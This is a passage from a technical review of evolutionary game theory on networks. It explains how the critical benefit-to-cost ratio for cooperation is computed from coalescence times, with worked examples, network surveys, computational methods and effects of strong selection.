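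The volume order can rank any two structures, but it treats every combination of payoffs as equally likely. It also counts many games in which cooperation is in the individual's own interest, because the definition of a cooperation game does not require helping to be costly. A structure can rank higher and still be worse for cooperation in the particular game a biologist wants to explain.

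## A formula for any network, 2016–2017

The exact ratios described so far apply mainly to networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, but in most social networks that number varies. In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Allen and colleagues found the critical ratio for every connected network under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs. Their result also covers networks whose links have different weights. A heavier link counts for more in the payoffs of the two individuals it joins and makes each more likely to replace the other.

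The formula is the same as for regular graphs:

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

The population size and the number of neighbours determine the three disagreement times on a regular graph. On an irregular graph, the time for a pair also depends on where the two individuals are, so it has to be calculated for every pair.

### Tracing ancestors backwards

Let p_ij be the probability that a random step from site i leads to site j. This is the weight of the link between them divided by the total weight of i's links. Two walkers start at i and j, and at each step one of them, chosen by a coin toss, moves at random. The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of steps until they meet. It is zero when i and j are the same site, and otherwise

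τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_ℓ p_iℓ τ_ℓj + ½ Σ_ℓ p_jℓ τ_iℓ

The 1 counts the current step. The first sum covers moves by the walker at i, and the second covers moves by the walker at j. Each pair of sites has one equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution.

As on regular graphs, the walkers represent lineages traced back in time, with each step going from offspring to parent. Suppose a single cooperator appears at a random site. The individuals at i and j later hold different strategies only if their lineages, traced back to the cooperator's arrival, have not met and one of them leads to the cooperator. Lineages that have not met lead to two different sites out of N, so one of them leads to the cooperator with probability 2/N. The expected disagreement time is therefore 2/N times the expected number of population updates before the lineages meet.

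Each update replaces one of the N individuals, so it moves one of the two lineages with probability 2/N. The lineages therefore need an average of N/2 updates for each step of the walkers, or τ_ij × N/2 in total. Multiplying this total by 2/N gives τ_ij, so the disagreement time equals the coalescence time.

To obtain t_n, Allen and colleagues average τ_ij over the two ends of an n-step random walk. The walk starts at each site with a probability proportional to the total weight of its links, which is also the site's reproductive value under death-birth updating. A site with many neighbours is more valuable to a lineage, but more competitors contest it when it falls vacant. These two effects cancel, so the advantage of an individual depends on its payoff minus the average payoff two random steps away, as on a regular graph. The fixation probability is

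ρ_C ≈ 1/N + δ[b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂]/(2N)

The same three times give the structure coefficient for other two-strategy games, σ = (t₂ + t₃ − t₁)/(t₁ + t₂ − t₃).

### The row of four

The row of four, whose critical ratio is 4, is small enough to solve by hand. Number the sites 1 to 4. The row is symmetric, so there are only four different coalescence times:

- τ₁₂ = 1 + ¼τ₁₃
- τ₂₃ = 1 + ½τ₁₃
- τ₁₃ = 1 + ½τ₂₃ + ¼τ₁₂ + ¼τ₁₄
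- τ₁₄ = 1 + τ₁₃

In the first equation, if the walker at site 1 moves, it has to go to site 2, where it meets the other walker. If the walker at site 2 moves, it goes to site 1 half the time and meets the other walker there, and otherwise goes to site 3. The walkers therefore end up at sites 1 and 3 with probability ¼.

Substituting the other equations into the third gives τ₁₃ = 2 + (9/16)τ₁₃, so τ₁₃ = 32/7. The rest follow:

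| Pair | Coalescence time |
|---|---|
| An end and its neighbour | 15/7 |
| The two middle sites | 23/7 |
| Two sites apart | 32/7 |
| The two ends | 39/7 |

The next step is to find how often a random walk connects each kind of pair. The ends have one neighbour each and the middle sites have two, so the walk starts at each end with probability 1/6 and at each middle site with probability 1/3. Its starting and finishing sites then form these pairs with the following probabilities:

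| Pair | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same site | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| An end and its neighbour | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The two middle sites | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Two sites apart | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The two ends | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

Multiplying each column by the coalescence times gives

- t₁ = 2/3 × 15/7 + 1/3 × 23/7 = 53/21
- t₂ = 1/3 × 32/7 = 32/21
- t₃ = 1/2 × 15/7 + 5/12 × 23/7 + 1/12 × 39/7 = 61/21

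The critical ratio is therefore (32/21)/(61/21 − 53/21) = 32/8 = 4. The formula for the fixation probability gives 1/4 + δ(b − 4c)/21, as before.

Cooperation can spread here because t₃ is larger than t₁. A three-step walk connects the middle pair more often than a one-step walk does, and it sometimes connects the two ends, which disagree for the longest time.

### Why a star gives an infinite ratio

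On a star, a random walk alternates between the hub and the leaves. After either one step or three, a walk that started at the hub is at a random leaf, and a walk that started at a leaf is at the hub. So t₃ equals t₁, the benefit term disappears, and the ratio is infinite for any number of leaves.

*Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) gives the coalescence times for a star with n leaves as 3 − 4/(n + 1) for the hub and a leaf, and 4 − 4/(n + 1) for two leaves. A star with two leaves is the row of three, and these times give t₁ = t₃ = 5/3 and t₂ = 2/3. The fixation probability is then 1/3 − δc/9, which matches the direct calculation.

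The same argument applies to every complete bipartite graph, a network split into two groups in which each individual is linked to everyone in the other group and to no one in its own. The star and the ring of four are examples.

### Surveys of networks

Allen and colleagues calculated the ratio for every connected network of up to seven sites with links of equal weight:

| Sites | Networks | Positive ratio | Infinite ratio | Negative ratio |
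|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 4 | 65 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 3 | 450 |

Among networks with four sites, selection can favour cooperation only when the sites form a row. The share of networks where it can, meaning those with a positive critical ratio, rises to 47% at seven sites. All but one of the networks with an infinite ratio are complete bipartite graphs. The exception is the triangular prism, a regular graph with N = 6 sites and k = 3 neighbours per site, so N = 2k.

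They also generated 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 sites using ten standard models, including random graphs, small-world networks and several kinds of scale-free network. The ratio was positive for 71% of them. That percentage depends on the mix of models and on how densely linked the networks were, so it is not an estimate for networks in nature. As the average number of neighbours rises, the ratio tends to rise and eventually becomes negative. They also surveyed 40,000 larger networks, with 300 to 1,000 sites each.

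In both the 1.3 million networks and the small ones, every positive critical ratio was higher than the network's average number of neighbours. Using that average as an estimate therefore tended to make cooperation look easier than it was in irregular networks. Another approximation uses the expected number of neighbours of a random individual's random neighbour, which gives more weight to hubs. It worked reasonably well for many networks, but networks with the same expected number still had noticeably different ratios.

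Even a full list of how many neighbours each individual has does not determine the critical ratio. Allen and colleagues point to networks of six sites in which one individual has three neighbours, two have two and three have one. There are two such networks, each with a central site and three arms. Solving the equations gives a ratio of about 3.02 when the arms have lengths 1, 2 and 2, and about 3.11 when they have lengths 1, 1 and 3.

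Irregularity does not always change the ratio much, however. Renton and Page (2019), in *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium*, applied the formula to two models of a sheet of 100 cells. The ratio is 6.68 for a hexagonal lattice, where every cell has six neighbours, and 6.69 for a more realistic arrangement, where the number of neighbours varies around an average of six.

Allen and colleagues calculated ratios for three large human networks:

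| Network | People | Average number of neighbours | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study, 1971 | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Co-authors of physics papers | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Facebook friends | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |

The Framingham and co-author networks have the same average number of neighbours, but Framingham's critical ratio is about a fifth higher. These figures describe the networks under the model's assumptions and do not measure how much benefit an act of help must provide in Framingham.

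The assumption that the network stays fixed can greatly affect the critical ratio. Renton and Page also simulated a sheet in which cells push one another around and a birth need not happen next to a death, and the critical ratio fell from about 6.7 to 2.83. When they kept the moving cells but required each newborn to fill a neighbouring vacancy, the ratio rose to 7.26, so separating births from deaths explained most of the reduction.

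### The chance that a neighbour chooses back

For large networks, the formula simplifies to an average. Suppose individual i picks a random neighbour, with heavier links more likely to be chosen, and that neighbour then picks one of its own neighbours in the same way. Let p_i be the probability that the second pick is i. If everyone has k equally weighted links, p_i is 1/k.

Let τ_i be the remeeting time of site i, the expected number of steps before two walkers that both start there meet again. Let π_i be the site's reproductive value, scaled so that the values for all sites add up to 1. For a network without links from a site to itself, Allen and colleagues rewrite the critical ratio as

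(b/c)* = (Σπ_iτ_i − 2)/(Σπ_iτ_ip_i − 2)

If π_i/p_i becomes negligible at every site as the network grows, both sums grow without limit and the 2s no longer matter. The ratio then approaches

(b/c)* ≈ 1/p̄

where p̄ is an average of the p_i weighted by π_iτ_i. For a large regular graph, this gives b/c > k.

The approximation can be poor outside these conditions. In the row of four, p_i is 1/2 at the ends and 3/4 in the middle, so p̄ is 25/37 and the approximation gives about 1.5 instead of 4. On a large star, it gives about 2, although the exact ratio is infinite. The approximation doesn't improve as the star gets larger, because the hub always has half the total reproductive value.

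When the approximation does apply, cooperation is easiest if neighbours are likely to choose each other. This happens when each individual has one especially strong tie. Suppose everyone in a large population has one partner with a link of weight w and k other neighbours with links of weight 1. The critical ratio is

(b/c)* = (w + k)²/(w² + k)

If each individual has one partner linked with weight w and three other neighbours linked with weight 1, the critical ratio is 4 when w = 1, 3 when w = 3 and 1.64 when w = 10. It approaches 1 as w increases further. The ratio falls because strongly linked partners mostly help each other, and when one dies, the other's offspring usually replaces it, so a cooperator's help goes mainly to another cooperator.

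A strong tie can make cooperation possible even when everyone is linked to everyone else. In a population of 100 where each individual has one special partner, the critical ratio becomes positive once the link between partners is more than 12 times as strong as each other link. When the partner link is 100 times as strong, the critical ratio is about 4.1, even though partners account for only half of each individual's interactions.

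Because strong ties matter, researchers should account for the strength of ties when they build networks from field data. Allen and colleagues studied herds of Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. When they linked every pair of animals ever seen together, with equal weights, the networks were dense and behaved like well-mixed populations. When they gave most of the weight to pairs seen together more often than chance would predict, the networks could support cooperation. Allen and colleagues also analysed associations among bottlenose dolphins and grooming among rhesus macaques. They caution that the ratio depends on what a link means and should be interpreted for a specific behaviour.

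### Changing a few links

With an exact formula, researchers can calculate the effect of adding a link. Allen and colleagues call such changes graph surgery. A star cannot support cooperation, but joining two stars at their hubs gives a finite ratio. The ratio is 4 when each star has one leaf (the row of four), is about 2.7 when each has ten, and approaches 5/2 as the number of leaves grows.

When one hub dies, the new link between the hubs lets the other hub compete with the dead hub's leaves for its place. The other hub receives help from its own leaves if they cooperate, so a star full of cooperators has an advantage over a star full of defectors when the benefit is large enough.

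The critical ratio also depends on where the link is placed. For stars with many leaves, it is 3 if the link joins a leaf of one star to the hub of the other, and 14/5 if it joins two leaves.

Linking the n leaves of a single star in pairs can also make cooperation possible. Allen and colleagues call this network a ceiling fan, and its critical ratio is 4(6n − 7)/(3n − 16). The ratio is −17 with four leaves and 58 with six, and it approaches 8 as n grows.

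If many large stars have their hubs linked to one another, the ratio approaches 3/2, while the average number of neighbours approaches 2. A positive ratio can therefore be lower than the average number of neighbours, though no network in the random or small-graph surveys had this property.

### Joining uncooperative societies

Fotouhi and colleagues studied such connections systematically. They considered groups that do not support cooperation on their own, such as cliques (complete graphs), whose ratios are always negative. When they joined two large cliques of n individuals, the ratio became positive, but its size depended strongly on how they made the connection:

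| Connection between two cliques | Approximate ratio for large n | Value for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One direct link | n² | 400 |
| One individual in between | 2n²/5 | 160 |
| A chain of two individuals in between | 4n | 80 |
| A chain of three individuals in between | 2n | 40 |

Selection could in principle favour cooperation when a single link directly joins the cliques, but only if the benefit were hundreds of times the cost. Adding more cliques also lowers the critical ratio. If m cliques of n individuals are each linked to one central individual, the ratio is approximately nm/(m − 2), or 40 for four cliques of 20.

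For two joined stars, the critical ratio stays low even when the stars are very large. If the link joins their hubs and one star has α times as many leaves as the other, the critical ratio approaches (8 + α + 1/α)/4 as the stars grow. This limit is lowest, at 5/2, when the stars are the same size, and rises to about 4.5 when one is ten times as large as the other.

They found similar improvements in less orderly networks. In one example, they added a few random links between four random graphs, three with negative ratios and one with a ratio of about 43. The combined network had a ratio of about 14. They also divided real friendship networks, including those of two school classes, a high school and a karate club, into communities. In every case, the whole network had a better ratio than any of its communities alone.

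Population size could account for much of this improvement. In a regular graph of 20 individuals, each with 12 neighbours, the ratio is −54. Two such graphs can be joined by cutting one link in each and connecting the four individuals who lost a neighbour with two links between the graphs. Everyone still has 12 neighbours, but the population is now 40, and the exact formula gives a ratio of 28.5 wherever the new links are.

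A community on its own is also smaller than the network it came from, and would often have a worse ratio for that reason alone. A fair test of the effect of links between communities would compare the whole network with others of the same size and similar numbers of neighbours. But size cannot explain the results for stars, because a single star has an infinite ratio at any size.

Fotouhi and colleagues found that the combined network sometimes had a higher critical ratio than either group separately, so joining groups does not always help cooperation. However, they found no case in which two groups favourable to cooperation became unfavourable when joined.

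### The starting arrangement

These ratios assume that one cooperator appears at a random site. Several cooperators might arrive together through migration, or someone might deliberately place them in a social network. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, derived the critical ratio for any starting arrangement on a regular graph. The neutral benchmark for n cooperators is n/N, and under death-birth updating the ratio is

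(b/c)* = k[Nx(1 − x) − u]/[Nx(1 − x) − ku − kv]

Here x is the initial share of cooperators, and u is the probability that a random individual cooperates while a random neighbour of it defects. The third quantity, v, is the probability that two independent random choices among one individual's neighbours give first a cooperator and then a defector. If the denominator is zero or negative, selection cannot favour cooperation from that initial arrangement.

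For a ring of ten individuals, the formula gives:

| Starting arrangement | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| One cooperator | 2.67 |
| Two cooperators side by side | 2.50 |
| Two cooperators with one defector between them | 2.55 |
| Two cooperators further apart | 2.80 |
| Five cooperators in a block | 2.29 |
| Five cooperators alternating with defectors | 2.67 |

A second cooperator lowers the threshold if it is next to the first and raises it if it is at least three steps away. With b/c = 2.6, selection favours two neighbouring cooperators but opposes a single one. If the cooperators are placed at random, these effects balance and the threshold is the same for any number of cooperators as for one, as Chen had found.

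The difference can be much larger on other small graphs. On one example from Chen and colleagues, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation when it starts from a single cooperator, but a particular arrangement of several cooperators has a critical ratio of 42. On another, the ratio is 28 for a single cooperator and infinite for a certain larger group. Under birth-death updating, selection does not favour cooperation on a regular graph from any starting arrangement.

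On regular graphs, these differences shrink as N grows with k fixed, because the ratios for all starting arrangements approach k. The choice of starting arrangement therefore matters most when comparing small populations.

Calculating the ratio for one arrangement takes a number of operations proportional to k²N. Finding the best arrangement is harder because there are 2^N possibilities, and Chen and colleagues left open whether an efficient method exists. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* extends the calculation to irregular networks. It replaces n/N with the total reproductive value of the initial cooperators and uses the expected time during which both individuals in each pair cooperate.

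### The cost of computation

A network of 1,000 individuals has 499,500 pairs, and each pair has its own equation. Solving the equations by standard elimination takes a number of operations proportional to N⁶, where N is the number of individuals, so doubling the population makes the calculation 64 times as long. Allen and colleagues noted that faster matrix methods reduce the exponent to 4.75. For their own calculations, they used an approximate solver suited to systems in which most pairs appear in only a few equations.

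On a 2011 laptop, this solver took 12 seconds for 1,000 individuals with an average of four neighbours, and two minutes for 2,000. Solving times were less predictable for large real networks. On a computing cluster, the Facebook network took 25 minutes, the Framingham network 3.5 hours, and the co-author network 23 hours. The co-author network probably took so long because its equations were badly conditioned, meaning that small numerical errors could have large effects on the solution.

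*Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (McAvoy, 2026) gives a faster exact method for computing coalescence times. These times must be zero when both walkers are at the same site. Without that requirement, the coalescence equations would form a standard matrix problem, solvable in about N³ operations. McAvoy treats the correction needed to meet the requirement at each site as an unknown. Solving a system of about N equations gives these corrections, and the standard method then gives all the coalescence times. The corrections are the remeeting times with the opposite sign, so they are enough to calculate the critical ratio.

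Setting up the smaller system takes most of the time. The practical version of the algorithm needs about N⁴ operations. A more elaborate version reduces this to N³ log²N, but McAvoy expects it to be faster only for very large networks. On a laptop with an Apple M4 processor, the practical version had these running times for random networks with an average of 40 neighbours:

| Individuals | Running time | Peak memory |
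|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 GB |
| 1,000 | 7 seconds | 0.3 GB |
| 2,000 | 94 seconds | 0.6 GB |
| 4,000 | 26 minutes | 1.9 GB |

A standard sparse solver on the same laptop needed six minutes and 4.5 GB for 150 individuals. The new algorithm's running time depends on the number of individuals, not on how densely they are linked. For eight Facebook networks of 762 to 2,312 people, it took between 3 seconds and 3 minutes. Numerical accuracy remains a concern for networks on which random walks spread slowly, such as long rings or dense groups joined by only a few links.

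Because each calculation is fast, researchers can compare a real network with many altered versions. McAvoy did this for an email network of 986 people, generating 100 versions that rearranged the links but kept each person's number of neighbours. The real network's critical ratio was about 5% higher than those of all 100 versions, under each of three ways of assigning costs and benefits. The arrangement of its links therefore makes cooperation slightly harder than one would expect from the numbers of neighbours alone.

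## How far the ratio holds when selection is not weak, 2008–2026

Every critical ratio described so far comes from the slope of the fixation probability at δ = 0. If b/c exceeds the ratio, the slope is positive, and a cooperator is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant when δ is small enough. The slope does not determine how small δ must be. At larger δ, terms of order δ² and higher can outweigh the first-order effect, so stronger selection can oppose cooperation that weak selection favors, or favor cooperation that weak selection opposes.

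In *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (2021), McAvoy, Rao and Hauert accept weak selection as a reasonable assumption for many traits, because one mutation rarely changes an organism's overall reproduction much. As a counterexample, they cite the peppered moth, whose dark form spread quickly once soot had covered the trees of industrial England.

### A ring from weak to strong selection

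Under death-birth updating, a ring can be solved at any δ because the descendants of one cooperator always form a single block. One case McAvoy and colleagues calculated is a ring of ten with b = 4 and c = 1. Its benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 exceeds the critical ratio of 2.67, so weak selection favours cooperation.

Modeling strong selection first requires choosing how fecundity depends on payoff. Under the linear form, 1 + δ × payoff, a cooperator earning −1 has negative fecundity when δ exceeds 1. McAvoy and colleagues proved that, apart from a rescaling of δ, only the exponential form satisfies five natural assumptions. The most restrictive is that adding the same amount to every competitor's payoff must not change the competition between them.

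With exponential fecundity and averaged payoffs, the product formula for fixation probabilities gives these values:

| δ | Exact ρ_C | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.0995 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.700 |

The first-order estimate is very good at δ = 0.1 but useless at δ = 2, where the cooperator does slightly worse than a neutral mutant. The estimate fails because of the first step, when a lone cooperator earns −c and must beat a defector that earns 0 to spread. The cooperator's chance of producing a second cooperator before it dies is 2/(3 + e^(δc)), which does not depend on b. Once that chance falls below 1/N, no benefit is large enough for the cooperator to do better than a neutral mutant. This happens at about δc = 2.8 on a ring of ten and about 5.3 on a ring of 100.

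The relative benchmark gives a different result on this ring. The ratio ρ_C/ρ_D equals e^(4δ), so cooperators are more likely to replace defectors than the reverse at every δ above zero. At δ = 2, ρ_D is about 0.00003. The two benchmarks always agree for the donation game when selection is weak and payoffs are averaged.

Population size also matters. At δ = 2, the fixation probability is about 0.0995 on a ring of 100, as it is on a ring of ten, because a block that survives its first few steps almost never disappears. This is just below the neutral value of 0.1 for ten individuals but about ten times the neutral value of 0.01 for 100. The edge of a large block advances e^(δ(b/2 − c)) times as often as it retreats, so the block tends to grow if b/c > 2, whatever the value of δ. The weak-selection threshold of 2 therefore holds at any fixed selection intensity if the ring is large enough.

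### Reversals as selection grows

When δ is not small, "selection favours cooperation" can mean several things, and McAvoy and colleagues distinguish four tests. The two absolute tests are whether a cooperator's fixation probability, ρ_C, exceeds its neutral value and whether it rises as δ increases. The two relative tests are whether ρ_C exceeds ρ_D and whether it increases relative to ρ_D as δ increases. On the ring of ten at δ = 1, cooperation passes the first absolute test but fails the second, because ρ_C is well above its neutral value but decreasing in δ.

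Their most surprising example runs in the opposite direction, from opposition under weak selection to support under stronger selection. It uses birth-death updating on a star of ten individuals, with b = 5 and c = 1. A cooperator pays c once and divides b equally among its neighbours. For a cooperator at a random site, solving the model gives:

| δ | ρ_C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 |
| 0.2 | 0.130 |
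| 0.3 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.017 |

A cooperator at the hub loses 1 and receives 5 from each cooperating leaf. With three cooperating leaves, its payoff is 14, and at δ = 0.3 it is more than 50 times as likely to reproduce as a defecting leaf. Its offspring can only land on leaves, so cooperation soon takes over. The population must first reach such a state by chance, against selection. This almost never happens if δ is too large, but if δ is too small, the hub cooperator has too little advantage once it does.

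The result depends on how cooperators incur costs. If a cooperator incurs a separate cost c for each neighbour and gives each one the full benefit, the hub bears nine costs and the leaves receive more. McAvoy and colleagues found that, under this scheme with uniform introduction, selection opposed cooperators at every intensity.

For a star of 2,000 individuals with mutants arising in newborn offspring, they report a peak fixation probability nearly 140 times the neutral value. That peak is still only about 1 in 14,000, well below 1/N (1 in 2,000), because the neutral value is about 1 in 2 million. The neutral value is so low because most newborns on a star land at the hub, which has a tiny reproductive value under birth-death updating.

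On this star, raising the benefit b does not always help cooperation either. For any fixed δ above zero, a cooperator's fixation probability approaches zero as b grows without limit, because a defecting hub profits from the first cooperating leaf. This probability may therefore exceed its neutral value only within a range of benefits, whereas under weak selection it is linear in b, so a single threshold separates the benefits that favor cooperation from those that do not.

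Selection intensity also changes where mutants appear. In a star of ten cooperators, the hub's payoff is 44 and each leaf's is slightly below zero. Under neutral drift, a new defector arises at the hub 90% of the time. At δ = 0.1 this falls to about 10%, because the hub now produces most of the offspring and they all land on leaves. This shift protects cooperators, because a defector would spread most easily from the hub. The weak-selection calculation omits this effect.

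Random payoffs can also change the outcome when selection is not weak. If each cooperator on the ring of ten gives its whole benefit to one randomly chosen neighbour instead of splitting it between two, average payoffs stay the same. The critical ratio does too, because only expected payoffs matter under weak selection. But McAvoy and colleagues found that ρ_D eventually exceeds ρ_C as δ grows.

The difference appears when two defectors are left and a cooperator beside them dies, so that one defector and one cooperator compete for the empty place. With split benefits and b = 4, the defector has a payoff of 2 and the cooperator has 3, so the cooperator nearly always wins under strong selection. With concentrated benefits, the dead cooperator gave its 4 to the defector half the time. In those cases the defector has 4 and the cooperator has at most 3, so defectors can keep advancing however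 strong selection becomes.

### The order of the limits

Results for large populations under weak selection combine two limits, and the order in which they are taken can affect the result. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, formally defined the two extreme cases. If the weak-selection limit is taken first, the selection strength δ shrinks to zero while the population size N stays fixed, and then N grows. If the large-population limit is taken first, N grows while δ stays fixed, and then δ shrinks to zero.

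Their simplest illustration has no game in it. A mutant has fecundity 1 + s and everyone else has fecundity 1. In the Moran process its fixation probability is

ρ = [1 − (1 + s)^(−1)] / [1 − (1 + s)^(−N)]

When weak selection comes first, this becomes 1/N + s/2. When large population size comes first and s is positive, it becomes s. For an advantage of s = 0.001 the exact values compare with the two approximations as follows:

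| N | Exact | Weak selection first | Large population first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |

The product Ns determines which approximation works. An advantage of 0.1% is weak selection in a population of 100 but not in one of 10,000, where selection acts over enough steps to outweigh chance.

In this example, selection favours the mutant whenever s is positive, whichever limit is taken first. For games, Sample and Allen proved that the two orders can give different results. If the weak-selection limit is taken first, cooperators pass the neutral test in a large well-mixed population when R + 2S > T + 2P, which is the one-third law. If the large-population limit is taken first, they need both S > P and R + S > T + P, borderline cases aside. The condition S > P means that a single cooperator must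 earn more than the defectors around it. The relative benchmark, R + S > T + P, is the same in both orders.

In one stag hunt, each hunter gets 5 from a joint hunt, a lone stag hunter gets nothing and a hare hunter gets 1. Because R + 2S is 5 and T + 2P is 3, a single stag hunter's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value if the weak-selection limit is taken before the large-population limit. If the large-population limit is taken first, the probability falls below the neutral value because S is less than P. At δ = 0.01, it is about 1.25 times the neutral value in a population of 100 and 1.13 times in a population of 1,000, but only 0.56 times with 2,000 individuals and less than a thousandth of the neutral value with 10,000.

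For the donation game in a well-mixed population, both orders give the same result, and cooperation fails the test in each. On a ring, the threshold is 2 in either order. For other graphs, according to Sample and Allen, the rule b/c > k appears to apply when weak selection comes first. They leave open whether the opposite order can be solved for games on general graphs.

### Rankings of strategies

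The order of the strategies might stay the same even if the exact fixation probabilities change with δ. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* for well-mixed populations with rare mutation, ranking strategies by how common they are in the long run.

For two strategies and two players the order holds at every intensity, provided individuals update by imitating others with a probability that depends on the payoff difference. The reason is easy to see for the Fermi rule, a common form of pairwise comparison in which one individual copies another with probability

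1 / [1 + e^(−δ × payoff difference)]

With i cooperators, a step down is e^(−δD_i) times as likely as a step up, where D_i is the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors'. Multiplying over all states gives

ρ_C/ρ_D = e^(δ(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_{N−1}))

The selection intensity δ affects the size of the exponent but not its sign, so defectors are more common than cooperators in the well-mixed donation game at any δ.

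With three players, this argument still works for the Fermi rule but not for every similar rule. Wu and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which the order stayed fixed under the Fermi rule but reversed under another S-shaped imitation function that looks almost the same. Small differences between the two curves far from zero determine how quickly unlikely steps become impossible, but have no effect under weak selection.

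With three strategies, the ranking of strategies can change as selection grows stronger, even in two-player games. Wu and colleagues found at least one change of rank in about a quarter of randomly generated games, and this share rose quickly with the number of strategies. They also proved that even when the ranking is the same under very weak and very strong selection, it can differ in between.

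One of their examples is a public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Under weak selection, punishers were the most common type, but at moderate selection intensities defectors overtook them. A researcher with only the weak-selection result would conclude that evolution favours punishment in this game.

These results rank strategies within one population, whereas the critical ratio ranks population structures. The well-mixed result for two strategies does not carry over to structured populations, as the star shows. McAvoy and Wakeley found a milder effect in simulations with recurring mutation on graphs, where changing δ shifted the point at which selection switched between favouring and opposing cooperators.

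### Simulations on lattices and random networks

The most systematic simulations at stronger selection predate most of the exact theory. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, placed 10,000 individuals on lattices with four, six or eight neighbours each, and on random networks with the same numbers of neighbours. Half the individuals cooperated at the start. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and they recorded the final share of cooperators. They simulated a grid of 1,681 games, running each game 100 times under each of several update rules.

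In prisoner's dilemmas, the benefit of spatial structure practically disappeared under every rule except unconditional imitation, in which each individual copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour earned more. In stag hunts, lattices helped cooperation under every rule. Roca and colleagues concluded that the effect of structure depends so heavily on details that general laws for practical settings seem implausible.

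Part of the survey's result for prisoner's dilemmas agrees with weak-selection theory. Several of its update rules compare an individual with one random neighbour, and under pairwise comparison regular graphs never favour cooperation in the donation game. The survey also averages over a wide range of games, most of them very demanding. Its donation games all have b/c above 2, and on its payoff scale only a seventh of that range has b/c above 8, the large-population threshold for eight neighbours under death-birth updating. A small average effect is therefore compatible with a rule like b/c > k.

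Unconditional imitation has no weak-selection version, because individuals copy a higher payoff however small the difference. Its threshold on a lattice follows from comparing payoffs at a straight border between cooperators and defectors. With eight neighbours, a cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b − 8c, while a defector there has three and earns 3b. The defector switches if 5b − 8c > 3b, or b/c > 4. With six neighbours, the condition is 4b − 6c > 2b, or b/c > 3. Both thresholds are half the number of neighbours, so cooperation needs only half the benefit that the death-birth rule requires in a large population.

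The triangles in a network also matter more under strong selection. Roca and colleagues found little difference between lattices and random networks with four neighbours per individual, where the lattice has no triangles. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, around 40% of the pairs of individuals who share a neighbour are also neighbours of each other, and these lattices produced much more cooperation in stag hunts than random networks with the same number of neighbours. Under unconditional imitation, they also produced more cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas. Under weak selection, Chen's theorem gives all regular graphs with the same N and k the same critical ratio, with or without triangles. Two networks with the same critical ratio can therefore support very different levels of cooperation when selection is strong.

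Roca and colleagues tested the effect of selection intensity directly by lowering δ in the Fermi rule from 10 to 1 and then to 0.1, on a lattice where each site has eight neighbours. The effect of the lattice shrank at each step. When copying is almost random, a successful cluster has little influence on its surroundings, and local differences spread out before they can grow.

Their outcome measure differs from a fixation probability, since half the population cooperates at the start and both types may still be present at the end. To test the critical ratio, Allen and colleagues simulated death-birth updating on four kinds of irregular network with 100 individuals each, and estimated the fixation probability by counting how often a single cooperator took over. They set c = 1 and δ = 0.025, so the cost lowers fecundity by 2.5%, which they matched to the measured cost of a cooperative behaviour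 in yeast. The calculated thresholds were highly accurate.

This test is more demanding than the 2.5% figure suggests, because benefits are larger than costs. One of the networks has nearly six neighbours per individual on average, and in their surveys of random networks every positive ratio exceeded that average. Close to such a threshold, a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators has a fecundity about an eighth above the baseline. Taylor and colleagues had also found good agreement on small regular graphs with a cost of a tenth of baseline fecundity. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* that their weak-selection results extend to strong selection in simulations of a model where the game changes over time.

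These results do not give a universal upper limit for δ. Wang and colleagues simulated a game other than the donation game on a 100 × 100 lattice. In their game, cooperators pass the relative test only if the structure coefficient is above 1.7. A large lattice with four neighbours per site has a coefficient of 1.67, so weak selection slightly favours defectors. At δ = 0.1 that prediction is of little use, because both types persist for as long as the simulation runs.

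### Why no general formula is likely

The direct method for finding a fixation probability requires one equation for each possible arrangement of cooperators and defectors. A population of 100 has 2^100, or about 10^30, arrangements, so the method is practical only for very small populations or special structures, as *Evolutionary dynamics of mutants that modify population structure* notes. In a star, for example, the leaves are interchangeable, so only the type of the hub and the number of cooperating leaves matter. A star of 2,000 individuals therefore has only 4,000 distinct states.

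No shortcut of this kind is likely to exist for graphs in general. Sample and Allen report that Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak proved in 2015 that finding fixation probabilities on arbitrary graphs is PSPACE-hard when selection is not weak. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. An efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for all of those problems, including every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

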